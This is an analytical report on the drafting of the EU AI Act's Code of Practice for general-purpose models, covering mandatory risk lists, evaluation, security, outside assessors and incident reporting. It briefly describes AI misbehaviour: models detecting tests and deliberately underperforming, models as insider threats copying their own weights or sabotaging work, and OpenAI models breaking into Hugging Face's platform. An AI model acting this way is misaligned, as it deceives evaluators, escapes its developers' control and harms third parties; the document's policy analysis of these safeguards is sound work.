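The drafters agreed that some of the risks they had left off the mandatory list were serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws would address them better. They named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT examined each of these laws.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover recruitment software, but they require the software's maker to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its system or by giving users technical information. The maker usually can't retrain another company's model. In CDT's reading, the duty to check training data for bias helps only if the same company provides both the model and the system. These rules also won't apply until December 2027. Many products built on systemic-risk models, such as general chatbots,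 may not count as high-risk.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for engines instead of leaving each vehicle's maker to deal with the engine's faults. The comparison works for bias, since a developer that fixes a model improves every product built on it. It works less well for harms that depend on how a company uses the model.

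The draft's best example is the GDPR, which requires companies to limit their use of personal data and sometimes to assess the effects on privacy in advance. But European data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data and therefore falls under the law.

The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models isn't covered. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of the largest digital companies, requires no such assessment.

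In June 2026 the European Parliament addressed one of the omitted risks by approving a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, together with changes to simplify the AI Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The ban supports the drafters' view that such harms can be handled outside the Code, but it also suggests that the laws in force in March 2025 weren't enough.

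The chairs also argued that many companies already used similar safety frameworks and would find the Code easier to follow. Existing practice can make a rule easier to follow, but it can't determine what the Act requires. The signatories of the joint letter replied that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way.

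### The objection that the list was too long

Hugging Face thought the mandatory list contained too many risks. It accepted cyber offence, for which developers can describe plausible attacks and measure a model's abilities, but objected to the other three. It cited a study that found current models posed no immediate biological risk. It saw no convincing evidence that more advanced models played a major role in misinformation on online platforms, and it considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

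Hugging Face's practical concern was that there was no scientific consensus on how to test for these three risks. Large companies could produce results that looked relevant, while small developers that rely on open, collaborative research couldn't show that they had done enough. Hugging Face suggested moving the risks to Appendix 1.2, at least until the Code's next review in two years.

Hugging Face's concern about testing was reasonable, but it is also a reason to require more research. Its dismissal of loss of control looks worse now, since OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face's own platform. Its argument about measurability also partly supports the rights groups, because researchers have tested models for bias for years.

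### What the final Code requires

On the day the negotiators sent their letter, several of them met the AI Office's experts. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thought afterwards that there was room for improvement (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*).

The drafters did then change the process. In the final Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), the same four risks remain mandatory, though they are now in Appendix 1.4. But Measure 2.1 also requires every provider to go through three steps for other risks:

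1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and be systemic, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses their nature and sources.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks that the model actually poses.

When compiling the list, providers must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The Third Draft also added public mental health and the concentration of power. It widened its description of manipulation to cover people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and stated that manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

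The provider in the hiring example must therefore consider and analyse discrimination before ruling it out. The provider can still rule it out because, under the final Code, an essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Increasing with a model's capabilities or reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, so CDT's arguments about scale and dialect prejudice would help but might not be enough.

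The critics got a compulsory review of fundamental rights, but discrimination didn't return to the mandatory list. WITNESS got part of what it requested. When providers compile their lists of risks, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific advisers, but they still decide what to include.

Benifei accepted the result. He and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the AI Act, thought the Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, including on fundamental rights, despite heavy lobbying (CADE, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*).

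The chairs of the safety groups still favoured a narrow reading. In a statement issued with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they asked the Commission to clarify that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". On that reading, providers would have to consider discrimination in hiring but usually wouldn't have to test for it.

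## Testing, security and reporting for the most advanced models

After a company has worked out which risks to assess, the third draft's safety and security section (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires it to measure them, decide whether they are acceptable and protect the model from theft. The company makes almost all the decisions itself. It sends its documents to the AI Office but doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

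### One model, from planning to release

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the Act's threshold, and sell access to it in the EU. It must estimate the computation before training starts and notify the AI Office within two weeks. Within four more weeks, it must have a Safety and Security Framework in place and send the AI Office an assessment of whether the Framework is adequate for this model, with its forecasts, testing plans and any risks it expects during development.

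The Framework centres on risk tiers, which are levels of capability or harm that the company defines in advance. For each of the four selected risks, the tiers must be measurable and at least one must be unacceptable. The drafters gave an example for cyber offence but stressed that they weren't endorsing its content. In the example, a model reaches the unacceptable tier if it can "completely automate cyberattacks" on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost.

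The company must also forecast when it will first have a model with such capabilities, if possible as a date range or probability distribution. The second draft had required forecasts of when models would reach each tier. The third draft limits the forecast to capabilities because outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict.

Before training starts, the company sets milestones for checking the model. It might check each time the computation doubles, for example at 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations, or before it gives the model internet access. At each milestone, it must assess whether the model could reach a tier before the next one without adequate safeguards in place. If the tests at 4 × 10^25 suggest that the finished model will reach the unacceptable cyber tier, the company would first need security that can withstand state attackers, according to the draft's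 example. The draft notes that such security doesn't exist yet, so the company would have to stop training or find some other way to keep the model below the tier.

If the model stays below the tier, the company evaluates it more fully before release. Evaluators must find the limit of what the model can do. That may mean removing its safeguards, fine-tuning it or giving it extra tools, since a capable attacker might do the same. They must also guard against a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms. The draft gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to evaluate most risks. But if a simple, rigorous test rules out a level of risk beyond reasonable doubt, the company needn't run a more elaborate one.

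The company then compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must either add safeguards and assess the model again or keep it off the market. Even if the risk is acceptable, the company must consider whether to reduce it further.

The company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release, explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. For the cyber risk, the reasoning might fail if outsiders found a way to make the model much better at hacking. The company would then have to update the report.

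The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues keeps most of these steps, including the 20 days. But it drops the early assessment of the particular model, so the AI Office may know little about that model until the Model Report arrives. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime.

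### What the drafters loosened and tightened

The Third Draft explains most of its changes in boxes after each commitment. It loosens many rules on checking and publication, and makes the rules on incidents and evaluators more precise.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessment after release | At least every six months | After a material change | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models |
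| Risk tiers | Comparable across companies where possible | Each company's own | Each company's own |
| Check that the company followed its Framework | Six months after release | When it updates a Model Report | At least once a year |
| Security measures | Required list | Examples | Required list, with alternatives allowed |
| Frameworks and Model Reports | Publish, with redactions | Publish where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
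| Whistleblowers | Channels and protections under EU law | No retaliation | No retaliation, as an example of good practice |
| First incident report | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |
| Incident records | 12 months | 36 months | Five years |
| Evaluators' qualifications | General expertise | Specific criteria, such as three years' relevant experience | Similar criteria, as indications |
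| AI models as insider threats | Not mentioned | Included | Included |

Providers had complained that frequent assessments would create too much paperwork for the safety gained, so the third draft ties most assessments to material changes. This saves work when a model hasn't changed, but a provider must notice a change before it has to act, and it has little incentive to look hard. Fixed dates would avoid this problem because assessments would be due whether or not the provider had noticed a change.

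The final chapter is stricter than the third draft in two ways. It brings back the six-monthly update, with exceptions, for example if the model hasn't changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. It also requires the company to record any failures to follow its Framework and the reasons for them.

The drafters removed the comparable scale for risk tiers because it contradicted the freedom they gave companies to define tiers in different ways, and they never restored it. They could have resolved the contradiction by limiting that freedom instead. Without a common scale, one company can adopt the drafters' cyber example as its limit while another stops at a much less capable model. The final chapter requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached and an explanation of how the tiers keep the risk acceptable, but it doesn't require an explicitly unacceptable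 tier.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, still saw value in the tiers, because a company that sets them in advance can't adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release. That is a little optimistic, since the company can revise its Framework, though it must explain the revision and send it to the AI Office.

Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code, thought regulators should eventually set the limits themselves. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Papadatos cited the US Federal Aviation Administration, which accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. But Papadatos conceded that such limits are hard to define for all AI risks while the methods for managing those risks are so immature.

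Even with this discretion, the final chapter required more than companies were doing in July 2025. According to Papadatos, no company's framework then fully covered all four mandatory risks. Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, which the company committed to covering when it signed the code. Meta's left out loss of control, and Meta made no commitment to cover it. CSET also pointed to assessments in which almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept.

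The drafters acknowledged that companies already commonly published redacted Frameworks and Model Reports, but they required publication only under certain conditions, to align the Code with the Act. Papadatos counted the published summaries among the final chapter's advances, while CSET thought the conditions greatly reduced public scrutiny. CSET's reading is closer to the text, which requires a company to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and exempts any model that is as safe as an earlier one.

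The second draft summarised companies' main duties under the EU's whistleblower directive, but stakeholders worried that the paraphrase might conflict with the directive itself. In the third draft, the drafters moved the summary to a recital and added a promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The promise also covered companies with fewer than 50 employees, to which the directive doesn't apply. In the final version of the chapter, non-retaliation is only one example of a "healthy risk culture", so workers at small companies lost that firm commitment.

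The third draft required larger companies to share testing tools and methods where necessary, but discouraged them from sharing test data in several situations. The drafters feared that test questions would leak into training data, or that malicious people would use them to train a dangerous model. Hugging Face objected to this change, arguing that openly exchanging results and data improves safety across the field, particularly where scientists don't yet agree on how to measure a risk. Both concerns are reasonable, and a company could share results without releasing a dangerous test set. The final chapter doesn't require companies to share and only recognises the advantages in a recital.

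### Outside assessors and the exemptions

From 2 November 2025, Measure II.11.1 would require companies to have independent external assessors examine every identified risk before a model's release, with two exemptions.

The first was for a "safely derived" model, which a company makes directly from a released model, for example by compressing or fine-tuning it. The original must have gone through the Code's process. The new version must not score higher on general benchmarks, have weaker safeguards or create new risk scenarios.

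The second was for a model at least as safe as another systemic-risk model on the market. The other model could be another company's if the developer knew enough about it. The new model could not have additional capabilities or score higher on tests of the relevant risks.

The company in the example could probably sell a compressed version of its model later without outside assessors. If it released a successor that was better at hacking, outside assessors would have to examine all the successor's identified risks, including biological ones.

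Hugging Face welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicate work on derived models, but the drafters warned that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. The weakest point was the choice of comparison model under the second exemption, which could be any suitable model released before 2 May 2025, even one that had never gone through the Code's process. A new model could therefore be exempt from outside assessment based on a comparison with a model that no outsider had examined. The company would also make the comparison itself, and benchmarks can miss a dangerous ability. However, a leading developer's new flagship would rarely qualify, because it usually outperforms its predecessors.

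A company that couldn't find a qualified assessor could still release its model if it had made its best efforts to find one, such as by searching early and keeping a public call open for at least two weeks. It then had to explain the failure in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The company could also turn down an assessor who wouldn't protect its confidential information, even if no other was available.

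Industry still objected. Boniface de Champris of CCIA called the external assessments burdensome, Kroet reported, and Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, complained that the Act doesn't require them. Papadopoulos is right that Article 55 doesn't mention outside assessors, but the drafters also relied partly on Recital 114, which mentions independent external testing "as appropriate". That wording supports outside testing in some cases but not for every model, which is a good legal reason for exemptions.

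Other stakeholders doubted that there were enough qualified assessors. The drafters responded with the delay until November and more detail on what assessors need, including time, computing power and, where necessary, access to a model without safeguards. Such access matters because an assessor limited to the public version may learn more about the model's filters than about its abilities.

After releasing a model, companies would have to let outside researchers run it remotely through an API. They would have to provide both the public model and versions without certain safeguards, and give free credits for non-commercial research on systemic risks. They could be more selective about who used the riskier versions. They couldn't retaliate against researchers who followed the rules, and could normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 days. Providers had opposed the "non-restrictive"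 access proposed in the second draft.

The final chapter keeps outside evaluation but merges the two exemptions into one and applies it risk by risk. The improved hacking model would now need outside evaluators for cyber offence but perhaps not for biological risks. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It can still use a comparison model from before the Code, but must allow a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison. If the comparison model later proves unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

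Researchers' access after release now explicitly includes a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) where available. But the exemption applies here too, and publication can be delayed for up to 30 business days, about two weeks longer than before.

### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's safeguards. The third draft therefore required security of at least SL3, the third of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at SL3 should be able to stop insiders and well-resourced attackers below state level.

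The second draft had the same goal but listed the measures a company must take. Stakeholders found this too prescriptive, so the third draft turned the measures into examples, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them. Companies gained more freedom in how they protect their models, but the standard of protection was not lowered.

The third draft raised the standard for security against state attackers, though the drafters' summary of changes didn't mention it. The second draft only encouraged stronger security against these attackers, while the third required companies to work towards and implement SL4 if they could reasonably foresee such attacks. This was a demanding duty, because a leading developer can hardly rule out that a government will try to steal its best model.

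The third draft also adds AI models to the list of possible insider threats, because a model used inside the company might copy its own weights elsewhere or sabotage the company's work. Running models in isolated environments is one defence.

In the final chapter, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This minimum is still close to RAND's SL3, but the chapter does not require that level by name. It also drops the explicit SL4 requirement, although the goal must include any other attackers the company expects. Companies must again implement the listed security measures or substitute others that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

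### Reporting serious incidents

Stakeholders broadly agreed that companies should report serious incidents, but they wanted clearer deadlines. The drafters adapted the deadlines that the Act sets for high-risk systems.

| First report due within | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Same |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity incident or removal of model weights from secure storage | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and removal of weights |
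| 10 days | Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | Death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Same, explicitly including mental health |

The deadline generally runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If criminals used the model to shut down a power grid on 1 March and the company found out on 10 March, its first report would be due by 12 March. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final chapter gives a company 15 days instead of 10 if the victim is seriously injured but survives.

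The five-day deadline is relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches of 2026. The final chapter covers incidents throughout a model's life, so the breaches aren't exempt from reporting just because they happened during testing.

But Papadatos pointed out that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, which excludes models that a company uses only for its own research. The third draft asked companies to consider notifying the AI Office if they put such a model into significant internal use, but the final chapter omits this request. Whether the five-day deadline applied in 2026 therefore depends partly on whether the companies had released the models involved or intended to.
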